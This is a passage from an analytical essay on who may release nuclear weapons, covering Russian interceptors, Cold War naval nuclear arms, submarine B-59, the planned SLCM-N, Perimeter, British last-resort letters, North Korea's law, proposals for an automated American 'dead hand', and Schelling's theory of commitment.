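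Russia still keeps nuclear interceptors around Moscow. The Soviet Union deployed its first system there in the 1970s, and the current one, A-135, entered service in 1995. Researchers outside Russia estimate that it has 68 short-range interceptors with warheads of about 10 kilotons. It is not publicly known who may release them. Because the interceptors are so fast and the distances so short, any human approval would almost certainly have to cover a whole engagement, as with Sprint.

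A false alarm in such a system could set off a nuclear explosion over the defender's own capital. If the interceptor exploded high enough, few people on the ground might die, but officers elsewhere would have to work out whose warhead it was. Firing by mistake would be especially dangerous in Russia, because its Perimeter system, built to retaliate after the leadership has been destroyed, reportedly monitors for signs of nuclear explosions. A nuclear interceptor could therefore create false evidence of an attack, a risk that conventional interceptors don't carry.

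### Nuclear weapons on American warships

The US Navy had the same accuracy problem as the Army, and solved it the same way. Kristensen (2013), in *US Navy Instruction Confirms Retirement of Nuclear Tomahawk Cruise Missile*, counts more than 3,700 short-range and other non-strategic nuclear weapons in the Navy's possession in 1987, for use by almost 240 ships and attack submarines. At various times in the Cold War, the Navy's ships and submarines carried these four nuclear missiles and rockets for use against aircraft or submarines:

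| Weapon | Target | Yield | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos, a ship's long-range missile | Aircraft | About 5 kilotons | 1959–79 |
| Terrier, a ship's medium-range missile | Aircraft | About 1 kiloton | 1961 or 1962 to about 1990 |
| ASROC, a rocket that dropped a depth bomb | Submarines | 10 kilotons | 1961–90 |
| SUBROC, a rocket fired by a submerged submarine | Submarines | 5 kilotons | 1965–89 |

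If two aircraft flew a few hundred feet apart, a conventional Talos missile's homing radar could not distinguish them, and the missile tended to pass harmlessly between them. Jamming made it miss by more. *Nuclear Weapons at Sea* (2021), from the naval history blog Naval Gazing, estimates that the nuclear version could destroy an aircraft 1,000 to 2,000 feet (300 to 600 metres) away. Its radiation might also have damaged the bomb an aircraft was carrying, so that it exploded with much less force. ASROC met a similar need underwater, because sonar gave only a rough position and the submarine kept moving while the weapon was on its way.

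Nuclear missiles had a practical drawback for captains, because a ship carried few missiles and every nuclear Talos took the place of one it could fire in a conventional war. Engineers eventually made a version whose warhead the crew could change at sea. As conventional missiles improved, the case for nuclear ones weakened. In 1986 Congress ended funding for a nuclear warhead for the Standard Missile, which American destroyers still use, on the grounds that Aegis was good enough without it.

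### Could a captain have fired one?

The documents show that some senior commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons, but not how far down the chain of command it extended. The Atlantic commander had it, and Bundy told Johnson that "senior" commanders could use nuclear weapons over the high seas against submarines about to launch missiles. Eisenhower had fewer reservations about anti-aircraft and anti-submarine weapons than about large bombs. But he forbade commanders to pass their authority on without his approval, and no released order gives an individual captain standing permission to fire a nuclear Terrier or ASROC.

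A captain would probably have normally needed a coded message from a fleet or regional commander to fire a nuclear weapon. It is less clear whether some captains received authority in advance during a crisis. The Navy had a motive to give it, because a bomber or submarine attack could have developed faster than a message could arrive. That motive is only weak evidence that it did so, as are the recollections of former sailors, who may remember a drill as a standing order.

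The physical barriers to a captain firing a nuclear weapon are also less certain than the rules he was under. Most American naval weapons had no permissive action link, the coded lock that the United States began fitting to its weapons in Europe in the 1960s. Ships relied on armed guards, locked magazines, keys and a rule that nobody could be alone with a weapon. A captain would have had great difficulty firing alone, but if his officers agreed with him, he could probably have fired without a code from shore, because the weapon and the people he needed were all aboard.

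The missiles allowed a little control after launch. The Navy made the original nuclear Talos and Terrier follow a radar beam from the ship all the way to the target, although it could have let them home in on their own. This kept a person involved throughout the flight and protected against a missile homing in on the wrong target, but not against a captain ordering an attack on the wrong target.

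### Submarine B-59

The Soviet Union also sent nuclear weapons to sea, and one of its captains may have come close to using one. On 1 October 1962 four diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying 21 ordinary torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo with a yield of about 10 kilotons by most accounts. On 27 October, at the height of the missile crisis, American destroyers found one of the submarines, B-59, and tried to force it to the surface by dropping practice depth charges, which make a loud bang but do little damage. Washington had told Moscow that these charges were a signal to surface, but the submarine's crew did not know.

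B-59's batteries were running down, the temperature in some compartments was above 45°C, and the air was so bad that men were fainting. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow, so the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not find out whether a war had started.

Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team on the submarine, described what happened next in a Russian book published in 2002. In his account, Savitsky lost his temper, shouted that war might already have broken out above them and ordered the crew to get the nuclear torpedo ready. He then talked to Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and calmed down. B-59 surfaced and later sailed away.

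Orlov does not describe the vote found in popular versions of the story, which usually say that three officers had to agree and that two voted to fire but Arkhipov refused. It is also uncertain whether the rules gave Arkhipov a veto. Merely being aboard did not make him senior to anyone in the crew's normal chain for firing the torpedo, although his position in the brigade gave his advice great weight.

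In his own account, from 1997, Arkhipov placed the danger later, after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew very low over it, fired past it and dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights. Arkhipov said a captain could easily have believed that he was under attack, then dived and fought back. That possibility is much less dramatic than an order to prepare the torpedo.

Historians disagree about how much of this to believe. Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that Arkhipov had "saved the world". Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian who interviewed veterans of the mission, takes the danger seriously but found that the surviving captains gave different accounts of their orders. One recalled an admiral telling them they could use the torpedo if an attack holed the submarine. Others believed they needed an order from Moscow. Some of Savitsky's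 fellow captains doubted that he would ever have given the order Orlov reported.

The claim that a single vote prevented a nuclear war is too strong, because Orlov's story rests mainly on one man's memory after nearly 40 years, and an angry order to prepare a weapon is several steps away from firing it. But the situation was dangerous whichever version is right, since nobody disputes that an exhausted crew had a usable nuclear weapon, no contact with their government and explosions going off around them.

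B-59 also shows why lost communications are a poor reason to delegate. The hunt lasted for hours, so Savitsky had time, but he lacked information. A rule that lets a captain decide when he cannot reach headquarters gives the decision to the person who knows least about whether a war is on. The American destroyer crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. If they had known, they might have stopped dropping the charges or tried harder to sink it.

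### Why the weapons left the ships

In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush ordered all nuclear weapons off American surface ships and attack submarines. Ballistic-missile submarines kept their long-range missiles. The Navy finished removing the weapons by the middle of 1992. ASROC, SUBROC and the nuclear Terrier were already gone, so the main weapon removed was the nuclear Tomahawk, a cruise missile for attacking targets on land. Bill Clinton's administration permanently ended the surface fleet's nuclear role in 1994. The nuclear Tomahawks for submarines stayed in storage until the Navy finished retiring them in 2013.

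Kristensen argues that the older weapons had little military value and caused constant political trouble, because allies with rules against nuclear weapons had to avoid asking whether visiting American ships carried them. Crews also had to spend time guarding the weapons and training to use them. By then, conventional missiles could handle most of the defence, so the Navy lost very little protection by removing thousands of nuclear weapons from places where a captain might have been tempted to use them.

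### The planned return

The Navy now wants to bring back the weapon for attacking targets on land. The first Trump administration proposed a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM-N) in 2018. Joe Biden tried to cancel it, but Congress kept paying for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025).

The programme formally began in December 2025. On 23 September 2026 the Navy awarded five agreements for prototypes of the missile and its canister, with work due to finish by the end of 2027, according to Naval Today's *US Navy picks companies for nuclear-armed cruise missile prototypes* (2026). In November Raytheon, one of the contractors, announced it was moving from early concepts into development. Satam's *U.S. Navy Contracts Raytheon to Advance Development of Submarine-Launched Nuclear Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that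 the Navy plans to put the missile on Virginia-class attack submarines and the proposed Trump-class battleship.

Congress wants a small number of missiles ready by September 2032 and the first regular units by September 2034. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who was then in charge of the programme, told a House committee in April that both dates were achievable (Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). But the administration asked for no new money for the missile in its 2027 budget because it was relying on about $2 billion from an earlier law. Senator Deb Fischer warned that the funding gap could make the Navy miss the 2032 deadline, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026).

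The battleship is much less certain. Trump announced it on 22 December 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Guided Missile Battleship (BBG[X]) Program* (2026) reported that the Navy would buy the first in the early 2030s. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* puts the cost of 15 nuclear-powered ships at about $275 billion, including about $23 billion for the first. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee rejected an attempt to remove $1 billion for starting work on the ship (Ceder, *The US needs drones, not Trump-class battleships, Democrats argue*, 2026).

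Support has weakened since then. Outlook India's *Trump-Class Battleships* (2026) reported in November that the Senate was moving to cut the early funding. Trevithick and Altman (2026) point out in *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* that opposition from both parties was growing even before the Democrats won the midterm elections. The White House has asked Congress to make an exception for the ship in the next temporary spending bill, due by 11 December, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Submarines could carry the missile even if nobody ever builds the battleship, and Wolfe discussed only submarines when testifying about fitting it to vessels.

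### For and against the missile

David Trachtenberg, a Pentagon official in Trump's first term, wants the SLCM-N, a nuclear-armed cruise missile, on surface ships as well as submarines. In *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N* (2026), he argues that a threat to answer Russia's use of one small nuclear weapon with an enormous strike would be hard to believe, and that a small weapon near the fighting would be a more believable threat and would reassure allies. He adds that Russia has at least ten times as many such weapons as the United States, and that it kept nuclear-capable missiles on its ships after 1991.

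Andrew Weber, who ran the Pentagon's nuclear defence programmes under Barack Obama, opposes the missile in Defense One's *Trump's new 'battleship' should not carry nukes*. He would rather have adversaries fear an overwhelming response than expect a small one. He thinks small weapons are more likely to be used in a regional war, which could then grow into a full nuclear exchange. He also objects that the American military often fires conventional cruise missiles, so an enemy watching one approach could not tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

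Trachtenberg is right that an overwhelming response to a single small explosion may not be believable. But the United States already has lesser options, with low-yield warheads on ballistic-missile submarines and low-yield bombs for aircraft. Supporters of the new missile reply that aircraft take time to prepare and their bases are vulnerable, and that attack submarines could be closer to more places. These arguments concern convenience and visibility more than an ability the United States lacks, and reasonable people can disagree about whether the missile is worth the money.

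His reply on mistaken identity is weaker. He says Russia has deployed both nuclear and conventional missiles for decades and does not seem to find this destabilising. Even if that is true, it is little evidence of how a Russian or Chinese officer would react to a dozen American cruise missiles approaching during a war. In 2026 the destroyer Spruance could launch dozens of Tomahawks at Iran without anybody wondering whether they were nuclear, because the Navy had no nuclear ones. Reintroducing them would end that certainty, whoever had the authority to fire.

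Trachtenberg also points out that thousands of small American nuclear weapons in Cold War Europe did not lead to a nuclear war. But their presence encouraged Eisenhower to give commanders the authority to use them first, and the risk of nuclear war could have been serious in each decade even though none happened.

### Who would release the new missile

No public proposal would give a captain or regional commander authority to launch SLCM-N. Wolfe said it was meant to give the president more options, and that the Navy was developing fire controls that meet the safety and security rules for nuclear weapons. He also said doctrine, training and policy still had to be worked out. Until the government says otherwise, only the president can order its use, as with other American nuclear weapons.

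The need for speed is not a reason to change that rule for the new missile. The old nuclear Tomahawk had a range of 2,500 km and flew at roughly 880 km/h, so it could take nearly three hours to reach a distant target. If the new missile is similar, a delay of ten minutes, or even an hour, while the president decides would rarely determine whether the strike is useful. The new missile is also a weapon for attacking land targets and could not defend its own ship against an incoming missile, whereas Terrier was meant to stop incoming bombers.

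Someone might still argue for advance authority on two other grounds. A submarine can be out of contact for long periods, as B-59 was, so someone may propose letting its captain act if messages stop. And a battleship carrying nuclear missiles would be a valuable target, so its captain could face losing them in an ordinary naval battle. Eisenhower's question about the torpedoed carrier would then be harder to answer, because the ship would have nuclear weapons aboard and an enemy might have sunk it without knowing or caring that it did.

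Neither argument for advance authority is strong. If the president cannot reach one submarine, another can carry out the order. The United States would still have its ballistic-missile submarines if it lost a few cruise missiles. The battleship's captain could defend the ship with conventional weapons, in automatic mode if necessary, while the nuclear missiles stayed locked in their launchers.

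## Retaliation without a fresh human order

Eisenhower's instructions let commanders retaliate on their own if a nuclear attack killed the president or cut him off. Other governments also worry about a *decapitation strike*, in which an enemy destroys a country's leaders and their communications. The enemy might then escape retaliation even if most of the victim's missiles survived, because nobody would be left to order their launch. The table sets out six ways of dealing with this risk. The last two are proposals that no state is known to have adopted.

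| Arrangement | What the leader hands over | Who or what receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Nothing formally, though the leader has to trust the sensors | Nobody | Not applicable: the leader decides before anything explodes |
| The Soviet "Dead Hand" | The decision to retaliate | Officers in a protected command post | After nuclear explosions and loss of contact, if the leader has given permission |
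| British letters of last resort | The judgement that the government is gone, and sometimes the choice of response | A submarine's captain | After an attack, on instructions written in peacetime |
| North Korea's 2022 law | The decision to strike | Not publicly known | When an attack endangers the command system |
| Full automation | Recognising the attack and launching | A computer | Once the leader switches it on |
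| Delayed launch | Carrying out an order already given | Submarine, bomber and missile crews | A few hours after the warning, unless the leader cancels |

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning leaves the decision with the president but gives him only minutes to make it. Around 1960, a study for the National Security Council raised doubts about launching missiles on a warning alone, since nobody could call them back. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a witness who remembered Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived an attack.

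By 1979 the American war plan included a version of launch on warning. William Odom, an Army officer on the White House staff, wanted it taken out. He argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough", that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos", and that their explosions could destroy American missiles arriving later. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, supported the option because it made an attack on American silos riskier for the Soviet Union. In 1981 Reagan signed a directive saying that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners very unsure about what it would do.

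Reagan's formula makes sense as deterrence, because an enemy only has to believe a quick launch is possible. But crews and procedures have to be ready for one, so a false alarm is dangerous even if the president privately intends to wait. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), American officials have usually played down the option of a quick launch in public and stressed the advantages of retaliating after an attack. George W. Bush criticised the high alert as a candidate and Barack Obama called for less reliance on it, yet both left it in place.

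### Perimeter, or the Dead Hand

Soviet planners had less warning time to work with, so they looked for a way to wait. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, writes that from the early 1970s they planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. That would work only if somebody could still give the order. Drawing on his account and on *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a book he helped write, the process goes roughly like this:

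1. The leader issues a *preliminary command*, normally after the early-warning system reports an attack. It connects the communication links and makes a launch physically possible. In a crisis the leader could issue it earlier.
2. The leader also authorises the command posts to retaliate without a further order if certain conditions are met.
3. The equipment at a command post checks whether it has lost contact with the leader, and whether seismic and other sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.
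4. If both have happened, the officers there can order a launch using their own codes.
5. Rockets carrying radio transmitters fly over the country for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order. Missiles in the surviving silos can then launch without their crews doing anything.

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the rocket system in the last step, while "Dead Hand" is a popular name for the whole arrangement. The Soviet military rehearsed it on 13 November 1984. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), Blair, a former launch officer, describes how a rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which launched toward a target area in Kamchatka.

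This system is in one way safer than launch on warning, though it sounds more reckless, because a leader who doubts a warning can issue the preliminary command and wait to see whether anything explodes. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that its purpose was to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders, not to deter the United States. Handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who worked on Soviet weapons policy from the 1960s, support this. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), Podvig's website, Khromov wrote that the Soviet Union could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on its territory. He was correcting the book chapter, which had called launch on warning the main Soviet option.

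The importance of the human at the end of the process is less clear. In 1993 Blair described a small team carrying out mechanical steps in an otherwise automatic system. The designers had also planned a version that would launch by itself unless somebody stopped it within a set time. The chapter reports that the Soviet Union rejected that version because the process might prove impossible to stop. Some officials still wanted it. Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department for military industry, complained in a 1985 document that colleagues were neglecting a proposal for fully automatic retaliation, which leaders would switch on in a crisis after notifying the enemy (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006).

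So a human did remain in the Soviet system, and Hoffman calls the officers in the bunker a "human firewall". Podvig is more sceptical and asks whether it matters if an officer or a circuit turns the key, given that the officer has orders to turn it when a red light comes on. It could matter a good deal if the light came on for the wrong reason. A single warhead launched at Moscow by accident could meet both conditions by killing the leaders and setting off the sensors, but an officer might wonder why there had been only one explosion.

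Some evidence suggests that Soviet officers did think for themselves. Podvig recounts that the missile forces' headquarters once sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error. But those divisions received a strange message on an ordinary day, whereas the officers in the bunker would have signs of nuclear explosions and no one to ask. RAND, an American research organisation, treats a false indication of attack in the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

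The system still exists. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (September 2026) shows from Russian procurement records that between 2018 and 2024 the military rebuilt much of a command bunker under a mountain in the Urals, buying enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 km of electric cable. Podvig accepts that the upgrade was big but objects to "reactivated", because Russia never switched the system off. A retired Russian general who worked on the bunker has written that the system can now run automatically as well as with an operator. Podvig says this was already possible in the 1980s, although according to his website in 2006, the Soviet Union never built an automatic version.

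Nobody outside the Russian government knows which mode it would use in a war, or whether Russia would still wait for explosions. In 2018 Putin described something that sounded like launch on warning. Podvig doubts that Putin meant it literally, because Russia has better radars but is still as close to its enemies' missiles as before. Podvig worries more about automation at the start of the process, when computers assess the warning and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

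### Sealed letters on British submarines

Britain is small and a few warheads could destroy its government, but it always keeps at least one ballistic-missile submarine hidden at sea. Each new prime minister prepares for the loss of the government by handwriting the same letter of instructions to the captain of each of the four submarines. The crew keeps the letter in a safe inside another safe, and opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and the deputy chosen to make nuclear decisions. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

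Historians and former officials usually describe four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, put the submarine under an ally's command, or use your own judgement. Only the last gives the captain the whole decision, but even under the other three the captain has to judge whether Britain has been destroyed. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

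This delegates the decision to a person who has lost contact with headquarters, like Savitsky on B-59, and British submarines can fire without a code from shore. The British captain's great advantage over Savitsky is time. If the submarine stays hidden, the crew can listen for days before opening the letter, and a broken transmitter in Britain is unlikely to stay broken that long. The captain also has instructions from an elected leader who wrote them when no missiles were on the way. But they may fit the actual war badly, since a prime minister writing in peacetime cannot know who will attack or why.

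### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea has gone further than any other state in publicly committing to retaliate without a fresh order. Its law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons. But if an enemy attack puts the command system in danger, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided beforehand. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reads this as a warning that killing Kim would not stop his weapons. American and South Korean forces have rehearsed an attack to kill him.

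The law does not specify who or what would launch. "Automatically" could equally refer to a computer or to an officer with standing orders. In Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a wire report from the time, analysts warned that Kim could raise the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation by delegating launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis.

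The trigger is also much looser than the Soviet one. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, whereas the North Korean law requires only danger to the command system, which a conventional missile could cause. In a war, South Korea might bomb a radio station or headquarters to hamper the North's army, unaware that the nuclear forces also used it. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, reports that constitutional changes made in March 2026 and published in November strengthen Kim's authority over the nuclear forces. Those changes are compatible with a plan for what happens if he dies, since Eisenhower also insisted on his own authority while arranging for others to exercise it.

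### The proposal for an American dead hand

No state is known to let a computer both recognise an attack and launch nuclear weapons in response. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States build such a system, because new weapons were taking away the president's time to decide. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and a stealthy one could fly low along a winding route that radars might miss.

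They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces and command links able to absorb a surprise attack. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack. Or it could put missiles close to its rivals so that they had equally little time to respond, in the hope of bringing them to arms control talks. Their fourth option was to have the president choose responses in advance and let artificial intelligence detect an attack, pick the appropriate response and order it. They admitted that this went beyond Perimeter, because the system would make its own assessment of the attack, and that an AI could not learn nuclear war by fighting many wars, as a program learns the board game Go by playing many games.

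Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, described in more detail how such a system would work. Soon after an election, the president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president which of those responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy about the switch, much as Belyakov had suggested. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a human would step in if they disagreed.

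The manual mode has some merit. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, according to Lowther and McGiffin, and a president who had thought about the options beforehand would probably decide better. The automatic mode is harder to defend, and "dead hand" is a misleading name for it. The Soviet system waited until the leaders were out of contact and bombs had gone off, whereas this one could respond to incoming weapons while the president was alive and in contact. That would be launch on warning without a human decision. If the computer determines which scenario an attack most resembles, it also determines how many people die in response, although Lowther and McGiffin write that their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide.

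Automation would also do little about the weapons that prompted the proposal. A faster computer cannot respond to a stealthy missile that the sensors have missed. If the first sign of an attack is an explosion in Washington, the ability to retaliate depends on which forces and communications survive.

Requiring the algorithms to agree would help less than it seems to. Suppose three algorithms each make a false identification once in 1,000 cases. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together only once in a billion cases. But if they use the same satellite data, and those data are badly wrong once in 10,000 cases, all three can be wrong together about once in 10,000 cases. American warning centres already compare satellite data with radar data to guard against such shared errors, and the comparison takes time.

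Most published replies have concentrated on the general idea. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted its eerie similarities to the Soviet system. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, quoted by Lowther and McGiffin (2024), thought that neither "that's crazy" nor a vague call for an automated response was much use, and asked for a debate about the technical merits. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) supplies some of that debate, although it covers early warning in general. Without data from real attacks, engineers would have to rely on simulations, which may be based on faulty intelligence. A model trained too narrowly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. Operators would also come to trust the system more than it deserved, because it would correctly report "no attack" day after day. Excessive trust would affect the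 manual mode too, since a president with a few minutes left may accept whatever option the screen offers.

### Deciding now and launching later

The first remedy that Lowther and McGiffin considered, forces able to absorb an attack, makes a less drastic arrangement possible. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded North American air defence, calls it "decide under attack". Under his plan, a president who receives an uncertain warning could order submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles to retaliate a few hours later. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the crews would carry it out. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, sets out four outcomes under the present choice between launching and doing nothing. Adding his third option gives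 this table:

| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Retaliation with nearly everything | The United States starts a nuclear war by mistake |
| Give no order | Retaliation only if the president or a successor can still order it | A close call |
| Order a launch in a few hours | Retaliation even if the president is dead, mostly from submarines | A close call, if the cancellation gets through |

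Winnefeld's plan would still let a president who was certain launch at once. That is a weakness, because the people briefing the president may sound certain when they should not. But the plan would help in the more likely case, in which they are unsure.

Delayed launch is slightly like a dead hand, because once the president has given the order, the crews will fire unless they are told to stop. Winnefeld thinks this could go wrong only if a false warning, a launch order and the loss of either the president or the whole command system all happened together, and he calls the odds minuscule. Falcone and colleagues note that an enemy could try to bring this about by faking signals across several warning systems and then cutting communications, but they argue that a false alarm would leave other ways of reaching the crews intact.

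As a further safeguard, the order could require crews to have evidence of nuclear explosions as well before they launched. The Soviet designers included a condition like this, and British captains have to look for similar evidence. The condition might prevent real retaliation, but the United States can tolerate that risk better than the risk of a mistaken launch. A crew that could not tell whether an attack had happened could keep waiting.

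The plan depends on having enough weapons left after a few hours. Suppose a country has 400 warheads in silos and 700 on hidden submarines. If it waits and loses every silo, it can still retaliate with 700 warheads. Launching early would add at most 400 more, and some of those would hit silos the enemy had already emptied. The country would probably not lose every silo. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survived a first strike.

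Even 700 warheads would still give an enemy strong reason not to attack. The extra warheads and the lost hours could matter if the president wanted to hit weapons the enemy had held back, but not enough to justify risking a war over a faulty sensor.

### Who still has a reason to hurry

States with few missiles, all based on land, have the strongest reason to launch on warning or to let someone else fire after their leaders are dead, because a first strike and a missile defence could together leave them unable to retaliate. North Korea comes closest to this description, and its enemies also openly plan to kill its leaders.

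Pakistan has a different problem, which is its closeness to India. During the conflict between the two countries in May 2025, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile was nuclear. The paper sees this as a significant incentive to use more AI. But sensors cannot detect the type of warhead, so a faster computer would only have produced a guess sooner. Pakistan would gain more from mobile missiles and a second command post far from the first.

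China and India are harder to classify. Both promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so both have to be able to retaliate. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, as claiming that China can retaliate before an enemy's warheads land. India has reportedly been negotiating to buy long-range warning radars from Russia, and it now stores some missiles in canisters that allow the warheads to stay attached. Both countries also have mobile missiles and submarines, and the pressure to launch early should fall as they build more of them.

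Su and colleagues describe a 2024 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could make even submarines easier to find. The study recommended adding missiles that move by road, which would give an attacker more to search for. Adding them is a better response than launching sooner, but it would take years, so a government has to start before its submarines are in danger.

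A state has an easier problem if its forces would survive an attack but its leaders might not. It can name successors, keep them apart and build more than one command post, as Russia has done. A machine helps only if an attack kills everyone with the authority to retaliate but leaves the missiles working. An adversary can also ease a state's fear of losing its leaders. Lowther and McGiffin write that after the United States learned about Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. South Korea signals the opposite to Kim by planning to strike him in a war.

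## Does removing humans make a threat more credible?

Some strategists argue that a threat is easier to believe when nobody has the power to call it off. Taking the decision away from humans can have this effect only if the adversary knows about it. The Soviet Union built the Dead Hand for a different reason, so that it could retaliate after its leaders were dead, and it kept the system secret. A secret system can't deter anybody, though it may reassure its owners.

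### Giving up the power to back down

The argument concerns threats that would be disastrous to carry out. In his 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling noted that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. If the Soviet Union had invaded France and the United States had answered with nuclear weapons, Soviet missiles would have destroyed American cities. Once the invasion had begun, a president would have been better off giving in, and Soviet leaders could have worked that out in advance. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, asked whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris", as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recount in *Out of the Loop*.

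Now suppose that the president could not give in. Soviet leaders would have had to choose between leaving France alone and fighting a nuclear war, and would presumably have left France alone. The president would have gained by having fewer choices. Schelling compares this to an army that burns the bridge behind it. An enemy who expected the army to retreat now has to expect it to fight. Strategists also use the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to, but this works only if the other driver sees it happen.

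The political scientist James Fearon modelled the idea formally in 1997. A leader can show resolve by *sinking costs*, which means paying for something at the outset, such as moving an army to the border. Or the leader can *tie hands* by creating a penalty for backing down later, for instance with a public promise that voters will remember. In the model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this is more likely to lead to war.

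A leader can break a public promise and accept the political damage, but a machine that launches by itself removes that option. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who calls automatic launch perhaps the most extreme way of tying a leader's hands, because a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described an extreme version of this idea in 1960. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a reprinted excerpt from his book, describes an imaginary device that would destroy all human life if a computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn thought that, apart from the risk of coding errors, the device would seem the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack. He then imagined extending it to lesser offences. The United States would publish a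 list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation.

Kahn described the machine to show where the logic led, but he opposed building it. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own, and the two lists of rules would conflict, since the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side to build such a machine. Above all, a failure would kill too many people with no chance for a human to step in. According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive and cheap, but also controllable and not prone to accidents. A deterrent probably cannot be both fully inexorable and fully controllable.

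A leader can also raise the risk of war without making it certain. Schelling (1980) called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". If two mountain climbers are tied together, one can't easily frighten the other by threatening to jump, because both would die, but can do it by moving closer to the edge.

Delegating nuclear authority to military commanders might work in a similar way. Schelling thought proposals to do this during the 1964 presidential campaign were partly meant "to substitute military boldness for civilian hesitancy", or at least to look that way to the enemy. Lyndon Johnson falsely denied during that campaign that commanders had any such authority. His denial left the dangers of delegation in place but removed most of whatever deterrent value it had.

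### Interceptors are believable already

The argument about backing down matters little for deterrence by denial, because nobody doubts that a captain wants to stop an incoming missile. An attacker may still doubt that the ship can stop it, and automatic fire can reduce that doubt by making the defence more reliable. If each of ten missiles has a 10 percent chance of getting through, at least one will get through about 65 percent of the time. If automation halves each missile's chance, that figure falls to about 40 percent. The attacker then has less reason to fire, but the same would be true if a well-trained crew achieved that result by hand.

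In a footnote, Schelling gives an example of a small automatic threat. Rioters may not believe that a tank's crew would use machine guns to keep them off, because that response is too drastic. A mildly electrified bumper protects the tank better because it is automatic and does little harm. A conventional interceptor is more like the bumper than the machine gun, because firing it is rarely a catastrophe.

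A nuclear weapon used in defence is harder to classify, because its purpose is denial but an attacker might doubt that a president would set off a nuclear explosion to stop a few bombers. Predelegation could reduce that doubt only if the attacker knew about it, so General Partridge's magazine interview probably did more to deter an attack than Eisenhower's secret instructions.

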